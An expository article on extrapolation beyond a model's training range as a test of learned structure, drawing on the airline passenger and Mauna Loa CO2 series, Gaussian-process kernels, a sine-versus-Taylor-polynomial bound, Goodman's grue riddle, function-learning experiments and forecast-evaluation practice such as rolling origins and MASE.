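# Extrapolation beyond the training range as a test of whether a learned model has captured underlying structure

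## Fitting a model and predicting inside or outside its training range

Extrapolation is prediction beyond the range of the data used to fit a model. A forecaster extrapolates when extending a sales record into next year, and an engineer does so when estimating how a beam will behave under a heavier load than any in the test records. Extrapolation has a poor reputation because errors tend to grow with distance from the data, but researchers in statistics and machine learning also use it to test whether a model has captured the process behind the data. A model that has captured that process, such as a steady trend or a yearly cycle, should still predict well outside the training range, while one that has captured only the local shape of the curve will probably predict badly there.

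Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, the free numbers in a formula, so that its output comes close to a set of observations called the training data. A straight line has two parameters, while a large neural network can have billions. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and observation. The MSE on the training data is called the training error. A low training error is weak evidence that a model has captured the underlying structure, because a formula with enough parameters can pass through every point, including the noise. Practitioners therefore set some observations aside, fit the model to the rest, and compute the error on the observations they set aside, called the held-out error.

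How informative a held-out error is depends on where the held-out points lie. The training range is the region of input values, or the stretch of time, that the training data cover. Interpolation is prediction inside this range, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. With a single input such as time, the range is an interval, but with hundreds of inputs, "outside" has to be defined separately.

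Suppose a ball rolls from rest down a gentle ramp and has travelled t² decimetres after t seconds. Someone who does not know this law measures the distance at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and fits a straight line. The line with the smallest training error is 4t − 2.

| Time (s) | True distance (dm) | Line's prediction | Squared error | Role of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | training |
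| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | training |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | training |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 | training |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 4 | training |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 3.06 | interpolation |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 8 | 3.06 | interpolation |
| 6 | 36 | 22 | 196 | extrapolation |
| 8 | 64 | 30 | 1,156 | extrapolation |

The training error is 2.8 and the held-out error inside the range is 3.06, so the line looks rough but usable. At 6 and 8 seconds the held-out error averages 676. The data-generating process, meaning whatever produced the observations, is the law of the rolling ball. Its underlying structure, the regularity that persists outside the training range, is constant acceleration. The line instead assumes constant speed, which causes little error over four seconds and a great deal over eight. A formula with a t² term would have recovered the law exactly and kept predicting correctly for as long as the ball stayed on the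 ramp.

### Two standard series

With real data the law is usually unknown, so researchers have to judge a forecast against what happened next. They have repeatedly used two records for this.

The airline series consists of 144 monthly totals of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. It is unclear who first compiled the totals, but RTseries' *Passengers* (2022), a help page for a package in the statistics language R, lists a 1962 work by Brown as the source. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made the series famous by using it as Series G in their 1970 textbook on time series. R includes a copy, which R Documentation's *Monthly Airline Passenger Numbers 1949-1960* describes as "the classic Box & Jenkins airline data".

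A rising trend and a 12-month cycle with a summer peak are visible in the raw monthly values that SMU (Southern Methodist University) hosts. The values range from 104 thousand in November to 148 thousand in July and August in 1949, and from 180 thousand in November to 272 thousand in August in 1953. The seasonal swings also grow with the level. Between those two years, the gap between the highest and lowest months grew from 44 thousand to 92 thousand, while the yearly average rose from about 127 thousand to 225 thousand.

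Forecasters often deal with the growing swings by taking logarithms. If every August exceeds its year's average by the same percentage, then on a logarithmic scale it exceeds the average by the same amount, and the swings stop growing. The example in SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure*, the manual of a commercial statistics package, takes this step before fitting the "airline model", a seasonal forecasting model that got its nickname from the series. The model works on the quantity

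$$w_t = (\log y_t - \log y_{t-12}) - (\log y_{t-1} - \log y_{t-13}),$$

where $y_t$ is the count in month t, and treats $w_t$ as random shocks, some of them carried over from one month and one year before. Leave the shocks out and the model reduces to a plain assumption: this August will beat last August by the same percentage by which this July beat last July.

The origin of the Mauna Loa series is much better documented. Charles David Keeling went to Caltech in 1953 as a postdoctoral researcher, built a precise instrument for measuring CO2, and found that afternoon air on the California coast, in the rain forests of the Olympic peninsula and in the mountains of Arizona always held about 310 parts per million (ppm). According to the Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve*, he then proposed a worldwide measuring programme, and money from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58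 bought four infrared gas analysers. One of them began work at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in March 1958 and measured 313 ppm on its first day. To Keeling's surprise, the concentration rose until May, fell until October, and did the same the next year, because plants in the Northern Hemisphere take up CO2 as they grow in summer and return it in winter. The yearly average also rose in both 1959 and 1960 because of fossil fuels and changes in land use.

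The record is now the longest series of direct CO2 measurements in the atmosphere. *Trends in CO2*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives 429.12 ppm for July 2026. NOAA has run its own instruments alongside those of Keeling's programme since 1974, and it calculates each monthly value from hours when the air at the site represents the wider atmosphere. Yearly averages in a data file from NOAA (2024) rise from 315.98 ppm in 1959 to 421.08 ppm in 2023. The rise has sped up, from an average of about 0.9 ppm a year over the first decade of that file to about 2.4 ppm a year over the last. The yearly cycle is only a few ppm, on top of a level above 300 ppm.

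Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams modelled the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record in their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, which made it a standard machine-learning example. The scikit-learn library includes a version of their exercise that fits the monthly data from 1958 to 2001 and extends the curve past the end. *Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model* (Rasmussen, 2024) keeps the method fixed and updates the published figure with each new batch of measurements. The airline series, in contrast, ended in 1960, and its final values are publicly available.

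### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it yields a forecast with an uncertainty band rather than a single best curve. In the chapter *Regression* of their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) formally define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a many-dimensional bell curve. For a time series, the random variables are the values of the curve at each date.

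The modeller starts with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The kernel's value is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the curve can change appreciably. Before the model is fitted to any data, this kernel makes smooth curves likely and jagged ones unlikely.

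Next come the observations. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing a huge number of random curves from which one throws out all those that disagree with the data. Because everything is Gaussian, a formula does the same job in one step. For a new input $x_*$, and a process whose average before the data is zero, the forecast mean is

$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

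Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of training observations, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The forecast is thus a weighted sum of the training observations, and the kernel determines the weights. The width of the band comes from the variance

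$$k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*,$$

which is the uncertainty before the data minus the part that the data remove. The observed values $\mathbf{y}$ do not occur in it. Once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the band depends only on where the training inputs lie.

A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, fitted to one noise-free observation of y = 2 at x = 0, predicts a mean of 1.21 at x = 1 and 0.02 at x = 3. The standard deviation rises from 0.80 to almost 1, so by x = 3 the forecast is nearly the same as it was before any data. A periodic kernel instead relates inputs by their position in a repeating cycle. With a period of 3, the forecast at x = 3 is 2 again, with a standard deviation of zero. A single observation cannot justify that certainty, which comes entirely from the assumption of exact repetition.

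In *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud warns that a squared exponential kernel generally will not extrapolate more than about one length-scale beyond the data. But kernels can be combined: adding a linear kernel to a periodic one gives a cycle on top of a straight trend, and multiplying the two gives a cycle whose amplitude grows, as in the airline counts.

Someone still has to choose the length-scale, the period, the noise level and the kernel itself, and this is what the marginal likelihood is for. It is the probability that a model gives the training data after averaging over all the functions the model allows. Its logarithm is

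$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12 \log|K+\sigma^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where n is the number of observations. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, reads the first term as data fit and the second as a penalty for complexity; the third is a constant. A very flexible model spreads its probability over so many possible data sets that little is left for the one that occurred, and a very stiff model misses the data. The textbook chapter illustrates this with artificial data from a process with ℓ = 1. A model with ℓ = 0.3 explains small differences between neighbouring points by sharp wiggles and almost no noise. A model with ℓ = 3 explains the same points by a slowly varying curve and a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood clearly favours the true value. It is still a calculation on the training data alone, so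 it can rank assumptions about how a pattern continues only by how well they account for the part already observed.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function called the activation function. Common choices are the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula and could not fit a curve. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the training error. The modeller does not specify a trend or a yearly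 cycle. The assumptions about how the curve continues are implicit in the activation function, the arrangement of the layers and the form of the inputs, and are much harder to identify than in a kernel.

### The claim of 2018

In the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield used the airline series in *Time series forecasting with neural networks* to warn that a network may fit well but forecast poorly. The explicit claim that extrapolation tests for structure comes from work on kernels. In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) built a program that searches through sums and products of simple kernels and uses marginal likelihood to choose among them. They ran it on the airline, Mauna Loa and solar irradiance records. The search often took hours, even for a short series.

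Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Compositional Kernel Learning for Gaussian Processes*, replaced the search with a neural network in which every unit is a kernel. The first layer holds simple kernels, such as the periodic and the linear, and later layers alternate between weighted sums, with no negative weights, and products. Since sums and products of kernels are also kernels, the output is always a valid kernel, and gradually adjusting the weights to raise the marginal likelihood can replace trial and error. They evaluated the method on the same three records and concentrated on extrapolation because they considered it "a much better test than interpolation" of whether a model has learned the underlying structure.

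They offered the sentence as a reason for their choice of experiment and did not argue for it. They did not define structure either, though they remarked that many time series seem to combine seasonal patterns, long-term trends and medium-scale variability. The claim is comparative, so a few misleading results would not refute it. But it relies on inferring the cause of a good forecast from the forecast's success. It is nearly a truism that a model with the right trend and cycle will forecast well as long as both last. We can infer from good forecasts that a model has the right trend and cycle only to the extent that models without them would have failed the same test.

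## Why a good fit inside the range does not settle what happens outside it

Sun and colleagues claim that extrapolation is the better test. Two models can agree closely everywhere inside the training range, so observations from that range give little evidence about which model has the right structure. The same models may predict very different values outside the range, and a few observations there can then rule out at least one of them.

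Any model has rivals that match it inside the training range, since anyone can change its predictions beyond the last observation and leave the rest alone. For the argument to matter in practice, the rivals must be models that somebody might seriously propose, and their predictions must diverge soon enough and widely enough for a test to separate them. The word "only" in the argument also needs a defence, because researchers can choose a model on grounds other than its errors.

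Two models that nearly agree inside the training range can differ outside it by an amount that depends on the type of curve. Suppose two polynomials never differ by more than δ between −1 and 1. By a classical result about Chebyshev polynomials, they can differ at x = 2 by at most 2δ if they are straight lines, 26δ if they are cubics, and 70,226δ if they are of degree nine. Hay and Sharon (2024), in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, prove a similar bound for any function built from known components. The error outside the data is at most the error on the data multiplied by a "condition number", which depends on the components and on the two regions. When the function is known only to be smooth, Hay and Sharon expect the error to grow exponentially with distance from the data.

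### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

A Taylor polynomial copies the value and the first several derivatives of a function at one point. For the sine at x = 0, the version of degree nine is

$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

The gap between this polynomial and the sine is roughly the size of the first omitted term, x¹¹/11!. Since 11! is about 40 million, the gap is negligible for small x, but each doubling of x multiplies x¹¹ by 2,048. The values below are for a training range from −π to π, one full cycle of the sine.

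| x | sin x | T₉(x) | Gap | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000004 | inside |
| π | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | edge |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 | outside |
| 5 | −0.959 | 0.090 | 1.05 | outside |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 | outside |
| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 | outside |

The sine and the polynomial would look the same on a graph of the training range. Outside that range, the sine keeps repeating between −1 and 1, while the polynomial goes to infinity. Both are smooth and have short formulas, and a scientist who had measured one cycle of something could reasonably fit either.

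### A limit on every in-range test

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how well anyone could tell such a pair apart without leaving the range. They call two processes P₁ and P₂ observationally equivalent on a range, to within ε, if

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(P_1(x)-P_2(x))^2\right]} \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over the inputs from which the training data come. So ε limits the typical gap between the two curves inside the range. For the sine and the degree-9 polynomial they find a gap of 0.0016 inside the range and about 230 between π and 3π.

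Now let one of the two processes produce n observations at random inputs in the range, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Someone who knows both formulas exactly has to name the process responsible. With t = √n·ε/σ, every possible procedure satisfies

$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr(\text{the procedure picks } P_k \text{ when } P_k \text{ produced the data}) \le \Phi(t/2).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound applies to the lower of the two success rates because a procedure that always picks the sine is always right when the sine generated the data and always wrong when the polynomial did.

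The proof starts from the best procedure, which picks whichever curve lies closer to the observations overall. Let S be the square root of the summed squared gaps between the two curves at the observed inputs. The procedure errs only if the noise pushes the data more than S/2 towards the wrong curve, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). On average S² is at most nε². Variation around that average cannot raise the average success rate, because the success rate rises more and more slowly as S² grows.

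Aguilar and colleagues give an example with 200 observations, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071. Then t is about 2.0, and no procedure can guarantee a success rate above 84.2%. The sine and the polynomial are much harder to separate. With ε = 0.0016 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 53% for 100 observations and 79% for 10,000, and reaching 90% takes about 25,700. With the same noise, choosing between the curves from a single observation at x = 5 gives the wrong answer less than once in ten million times.

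The bound holds for anything calculated from in-range data, including the training error, the error on held-out points inside the range, cross-validation and the marginal likelihood. It weakens as the noise falls. Aguilar and colleagues also give a simpler straight-line version, ½ + t/(2√(2π)), which reaches 1 and so places no limit on any test once σ falls to √n·ε/√(2π), or 0.40 in their example. The exact version weakens more gradually, with a ceiling of about 89.5% at that noise level and 99.4% at half of it. Without noise, a single measurement near π would separate the sine from the polynomial. So the argument that in-range data cannot separate the two functions becomes weaker as the record gets longer and more precise.

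The bound is different from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. The theorem implies that if every assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely, data give no information about the output at any unseen input, even one between two training points. Nobody believes that all assignments are equally likely, and assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs is enough to avoid this conclusion. But as Aguilar and colleagues point out, that assumption does not help us choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both curves satisfy it. Smoothness relates a point to its neighbours, so it justifies interpolation much better than extrapolation.

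### Validation just past the boundary

Aguilar and colleagues also tested the remedy this argument suggests, which is to hold back data just outside the training range and choose the model that predicts them best. They generated 200 points from half a cycle of a sine wave, between −π and 0, and added noise of standard deviation 0.01. They used least squares to fit a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and a straight line, then chose among the four models in two ways.

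Five-fold cross-validation splits the training points into five parts, fits each candidate to four of them and measures the error on the fifth, repeating until each part has been held out once. The boundary method fits each candidate to all 200 points and measures its error on 100 more points between 0 and π. Over 300 trials, the boundary method chose the sine form every time. Cross-validation chose it 244 times (81.3%), the degree-7 polynomial 37 times and the degree-9 polynomial 19 times. It never chose the straight line, so it erred only by choosing candidates that fit well inside the range.

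The perfect score depended a lot on the width of the validation strip, which was as wide as the training range. When Aguilar and colleagues narrowed the strip and kept the noise at 0.01, the advantage disappeared.

| Width of strip | Share of training range | Correct choices, 10 points in strip | Correct choices, 100 points in strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 65% | 78% |
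| 0.16 | 5.1% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 10.2% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.64 | 20.4% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.28 | 40.7% | 100% | 100% |

A thin strip did worse than cross-validation's 81.3%, because the candidates differed too little there to be told apart through the noise. Width, number of points and noise mattered only through one ratio, the strip's analogue of t, which is the square root of the number of points times the typical gap between candidates in the strip, divided by σ. The strip beat cross-validation in all 71 settings where this ratio was at least 6, but in only 4 of the 73 settings where it was below 6.

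Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in this experiment is low enough to make their bound vacuous, so the result is separate evidence and does not confirm the theorem. The experiment also tests only one target, a sine, and the four candidates already include the right form. With real data, the right form may not be among the candidates, and the boundary method can then only pick the least bad one.

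### Philosophical versions

Nelson Goodman gave the argument its most general form in 1954, using an invented colour word. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) repeats the original definition, in which a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 1 January 2000, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen before 2000 was both green and grue, so the observations fitted "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fitted "all emeralds are green", though the two statements predict different colours for emeralds found later. In terms of the bound, ε is exactly zero, so the ceiling is 50% however many emeralds one collects before 2000. The sine and the polynomial are a milder case, since enough data from inside the range would separate them.

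A natural reply is that the definition of "grue" includes a date and the definition of "green" does not. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) discusses this reply, along with attempts to restrict how a word may be defined and appeals to natural properties. Goodman answered that the asymmetry depends on which words one starts with, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Which of two curves looks simpler likewise depends on the functions used to write them. In sines and cosines, the sine is a single term and the degree-9 polynomial has no finite expression, but in powers of x the polynomial has five terms and the sine has infinitely many.

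Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the idea that we should extend the predicates people have already used successfully in many past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, thinks philosophers have neglected this solution. By Goodman's standard, a forecaster may carry a yearly cycle into next year because yearly cycles have usually continued. This justification is reasonable, but it rests on the history of other series rather than on any feature of the one under study.

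Philosophers also debate whether a theory earns more credit for predicting an observation than for accommodating it, that is, fitting an observation used to build the theory. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, which means fitting a model to the noise in its data. A theorist who overfits will fit the existing data well but predict badly, so a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist sensibly balanced simplicity and fit. On this account, accommodation is a fault only when the method has no safeguard against overfitting.

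Their account explains much of the value of held-out data, but it doesn't fully cover extrapolation. The degree-9 polynomial has not fitted any noise, because its coefficients come from the sine itself, yet it misses by 796 at 3π. That error comes from using the formula in a new region, whereas the usual criteria for choosing models correct mainly for the error of estimating parameters from a limited sample.

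Writers also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Early writers required the theory to come before the observation, as Dellsén (2025) recalls in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, while others have asked whether the theorist used the observation to build the theory. The choice matters for old records. A model fitted today to the airline counts up to 1958 cannot predict the 1959 counts in the first sense. It can in the second, provided that the modeller did not choose its form with the later years in mind.

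### Versions from psychology

Psychologists who model memory and choice face the same problem. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, warn that a model may fit well because of properties unrelated to the mental process under study. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalised a remedy that Mosier had suggested in 1951. The researcher divides the experimental conditions into a calibration set and a generalization set, estimates every model's parameters on the calibration set, and checks that the estimates are precise. Each model then predicts the results in the generalization set with those parameters fixed. After checking that the predictions differ enough to be worth comparing, the researcher chooses the model with the smallest error.

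Cross-validation also uses separate data for fitting and testing, but it draws both from the same conditions. Busemeyer and Wang show that this makes it less useful as samples grow, because the averages in the two halves converge to the same values. The validation error then converges to the calibration error, and the model that fits best is selected again. Cross-validation therefore can't correct for having observed too few conditions, though it does correct for having too few observations in each.

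The paper illustrates this with a simulated market in which the probability of buying a product rises along an S-shaped curve with its usefulness, measured from 0.01 to 5. Three models were calibrated on the middle of that range, from 1.51 to 2.50, and tested on the rest. A fifth-degree polynomial fitted the middle almost perfectly, and a two-parameter S-curve of slightly the wrong shape fitted it a little less well. Outside the calibration range, the S-curve did better, with a total error of 3.6 against 9.6 for the polynomial, which bent back down where the true curve keeps rising. The paper prints the same two out-of-range figures for a different split of the data, evidently by mistake, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. When all three models were calibrated on the whole range, the polynomial again fitted far better than the S-curve.

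Their other simulation is based on a real experiment on risky choices, with 29 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. It used the 17 combinations with small and medium payoffs for calibration and the 12 with large payoffs for testing. The simulated choices came from a model in which people discriminate less sharply between two options when the difference in their outcomes is more variable. The measure of performance within the calibration range was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 to a misfit score for every free parameter. Lower scores are better in both columns.

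| Model | Free parameters | AIC, small and medium payoffs | Misfit, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores variability, simple | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Ignores variability, flexible | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Includes variability | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The flexible model performed clearly better than the one-parameter model inside the range but more than ten times worse outside it. However, Busemeyer and Wang chose the true process themselves and gave one of the competing models its main feature. The simulations therefore show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does in practice. The procedure also assumes that parameters keep their values across conditions. If people weigh large sums differently from small ones, a model with the right mechanism could fail the test.

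In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) used questions outside the training range to study what people learn about a relationship. They showed 108 students a bar whose length represented the amount of a fictitious substance, and asked them to set the length of a second bar to show how much arousal it causes. Inputs could run from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only values between 30 and 70. The correct answers followed a linear, exponential or quadratic function. The students then answered 45 questions without feedback, 15 within the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

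The experiment was meant to separate two theories. According to an extreme associative theory, people store examples and answer a new question with the response to the most similar one. According to a rule theory, they work out the function. Either way, they can answer well between 30 and 70. For the quadratic function, 210 − (x − 50)²/12, someone who had found the rule would answer about 2 at x = 100, which is correct. Someone relying on the nearest stored example, at x = 70, would answer about 177.

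The students' answers went well beyond the responses they had learned and followed the general shape of the functions, with systematic deviations and large differences between individuals, especially for the quadratic. The extreme associative theory failed to explain these answers, and a hybrid model matched them better than the rule theories did. The hybrid only stores examples during training and does no abstraction until a question arrives. If the question falls outside the examples, the model extends them in a straight line. The students could therefore have extrapolated reasonably without ever learning a rule, which makes a good out-of-range answer weaker evidence that a learner knows the underlying function. A Purdue doctoral dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, also reports that people tended to rely on prior knowledge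 when they extrapolated, even when they had learned the training function very well.

### Finite test data and the appeal to simplicity

Data from outside the training range are also finite, so more than one function will fit them, and no finite test can establish that a pattern continues indefinitely. Observations out to 3π rule out the degree-9 polynomial, but the degree-27 Taylor polynomial of the sine stays within 0.002 of the sine all the way to 3π. At 4π it is wrong by more than 7, but a polynomial of still higher degree would fit data up to that point.

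A degree-27 polynomial can match the sine closely out to 3π, so a test over that distance does not rule out every wrong model. It can still be more informative than a good fit between −π and π, because nobody would arrive at that polynomial by fitting noisy data from the narrower range. Fitting a polynomial of that degree to 100 such points would produce high-order coefficients determined almost entirely by the noise, and absurd predictions at 3π. Finding the polynomial that matches requires already knowing the sine or having data out to 3π. A test outside the range is informative because it can eliminate the models that people had actually proposed beforehand, and it is more informative the more of them it eliminates.

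The appeal to simplicity is a more serious challenge to the word "only" in the argument, because in-range data together with a preference for simple models may be enough. In the boundary experiment, for example, the sine candidate needs two coefficients and the degree-7 polynomial needs eight. Each superfluous coefficient lowers the misfit score by about 1 on average, so the six extra ones gain the polynomial about 6 points. AIC adds a penalty of 12 for them, which chance can occasionally overcome. The Bayesian information criterion adds the logarithm of the number of observations for each coefficient, or about 32 for six coefficients and 200 observations. By this arithmetic, the degree-7 polynomial would beat the sine by chance less than once in ten thousand trials. The 81.3% success rate in the experiment is for five-fold cross-validation, and other in-range methods may do better.

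Marginal likelihood contains a comparable penalty, and for a time series it has a further advantage. By the rules of probability, its logarithm is a sum of scores for predicting each observation from those before it:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Every term is a forecast one step past the earlier data, so a long record contains many small extrapolation tests, and a kernel with a yearly cycle can score well on each new year. A competing model without a cycle also has to become more complex as the cycles accumulate. A Taylor polynomial would need a degree of about 85 to match the sine over ten cycles as closely as the degree-9 polynomial matches it over one.

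The simplicity preference works in these cases because the simple candidate happens to be true. If the degree-9 polynomial had produced the 200 points in the boundary experiment, the Bayesian information criterion would still have chosen the sine, because the difference in fit would have been far too small to outweigh the penalty for the extra coefficients. The choice would then have been wrong, and data from the training range could not have shown it. Which model counts as simple also depends on the building blocks, as it did with Goodman's colours. One-step forecasts also cannot separate models that differ only after the last observation. A kernel with a yearly cycle up to December 1960 and no cycle afterwards has exactly the same marginal likelihood on the airline series as a kernel whose cycle continues, so any reason to prefer the continuing cycle must come from outside the 144 observations.

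## How the test is set up and scored

The airline series ends in December 1960, so it can't be used to score a forecast of January 1961. Researchers instead cut a record at an earlier date, fit a model to the data before the cut, forecast the data after it, and compare the forecast with what happened. Whether the model passes can depend on where they cut the record, how far ahead they forecast, how they measure the error, and which simple forecast the model has to beat.

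### Where to cut and how far to forecast

In a contiguous split, the model trains on one unbroken stretch and is tested on the data that follow. A random split draws test points from the whole record, so nearly every one has training points on both sides. The difference is large on the airline series. If each month from 1957 to 1959 is filled in as if it alone were missing, using the average of the same month a year earlier and a year later, the MSE over those 36 months is 256, in squared thousands of passengers (the unit of every airline MSE below). If the record stops in December 1956 and the 1956 values are repeated, the MSE for the same months is 5,137. Neither method models growth, but filling gaps works well because the later year already includes the growth.

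The horizon is the distance from the end of the training data to a forecast month. It has to be long enough for the errors of wrong models to show, just as validation past the boundary in the sine experiment worked only when the strip was wide enough. Testing the yearly cycle requires a horizon of at least twelve months, while testing the trend requires several years because a straight trend and an accelerating one stay close together at first.

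The seasonal-naive forecast, the usual baseline for seasonal data, repeats the last observed cycle. With 1949 to 1956 as training data, it predicts that every January from 1957 to 1960 will match January 1956, and so on for the other months. Its MSE over the 48 test months is 9,565, so a typical error is about 98 thousand passengers.

With a single cut between training and test data, the result depends on what happened to follow the cut. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces this dependence. The forecaster fits the model up to one date, forecasts a fixed distance ahead, moves the date forward, refits and forecasts again, then averages the errors. The table compares the single cut with a cut that moves forward a year at a time, so that the forecast for 1960 repeats the values from 1959.

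| Year | MSE, one cut in December 1956 | MSE, cut moved forward each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1,720 | 1,720 |
| 1958 | 3,132 | 289 |
| 1959 | 10,559 | 2,426 |
| 1960 | 22,849 | 2,571 |
| All four years | 9,565 | 1,752 |

Traffic barely grew in 1958, so a forecaster who had tested only on that year would have thought the seasonal-naive forecast excellent. The averages of 9,565 and 1,752 come from the same method on the same 48 months, and differ only because the forecasts run up to four years ahead in the first case and up to one year in the second. An error reported without its horizon is therefore nearly meaningless. Rolling evaluation requires refitting the model at every step, and it measures accuracy at short horizons unless the record is long.

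Duvenaud and colleagues used another variant on the airline series, a learning curve, which plots test error against the fraction of the record used for training. They trained on the first 10% of the series, about 14 months, and on longer initial stretches up to the first 90%. Linear regression picked up the approximate trend and then stopped improving, while kernels that combined smooth and periodic parts improved once they had enough data. The kernels from their automatic search did best at every fraction. A learning curve can distinguish a model that has the wrong form from one that has seen too little data. But the test stretch shrinks as the training stretch grows, to little more than a year at 90%, so some of the fall in error may come from the shorter horizon.

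### Keeping the test stretch out of the fit

The test data must not influence the model's parameters, the choice of kernel, the number of training steps, or the preparation of the data. Modellers commonly subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before fitting. The mean of the airline data is 214 thousand for 1949 to 1956 and 280 thousand for all twelve years, so subtracting 280 thousand reveals some of the later growth to the model. A Gaussian process that returns to its average far from the data would then return to 280 thousand instead of 214 thousand.

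Settings should be tuned on a validation stretch taken from the end of the training data. Repeatedly using the test stretch to choose between models turns it into training data, even if no model was fitted to it. The hardest leak to prevent is the modeller's own knowledge of the test data, since anyone who picks a kernel with a growing yearly cycle for the airline series today probably knows how the series ends. Pretrained forecasting models can be contaminated in a similar way, because the series may be in their training data.

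### Errors and baselines

For forecasts $\hat y_t$ of the h test values $y_t$, the MSE is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h} (y_t - \hat y_t)^2.$$

Squaring gives large errors most of the weight. In the seasonal-naive forecast from 1956, the year 1960 alone contributes 60% of the total squared error. The MSE, which is 9,565 here, also does not show what kind of mistake a model makes. All 48 of these forecasts are too low, by 85.2 thousand on average, and that average shortfall accounts for three quarters of the MSE. The forecast has roughly the right cycle but no trend.

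The number is more useful when compared with other simple forecasts. The forecast in the last row below adds 28.8 thousand passengers for each year after 1956, the average yearly growth over the training data.

| Forecast for 1957–1960 | MSE | Typical error (thousands) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the training data, every month | 45,942 | 214 | 6.84 |
| December 1956 value, every month | 17,585 | 133 | 3.69 |
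| 1956 repeated | 9,565 | 98 | 2.92 |
| 1956 repeated, plus average growth | 845 | 29 | 0.71 |

A model with an MSE of 3,000 would have a third of the seasonal-naive forecast's error but still do much worse than a simple baseline that combines a trend with a constant cycle. A test of whether a model has learned how the swings grow should therefore use that second baseline. Beating the seasonal-naive forecast on a rising series may show only that the model has learned the upward trend.

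The last column holds the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2006 so that forecasters could compare errors on series with different units. For a cycle of m steps and n training observations,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The denominator of MASE is the average error of the seasonal-naive forecast one cycle ahead within the training data. For the airline series up to 1956 it is 29.2 thousand, so the seasonal-naive forecast, with a test error of 85.2 thousand, has a MASE of 2.92. The common reading of a MASE below 1 as "better than the naive forecast" is safe only when the test horizon is also one cycle. Here the test covers horizons of up to four years, and a model with a MASE of 2 would still beat the seasonal-naive forecast. The measure also breaks down when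 the training data hardly change from cycle to cycle, because the denominator is then close to zero.

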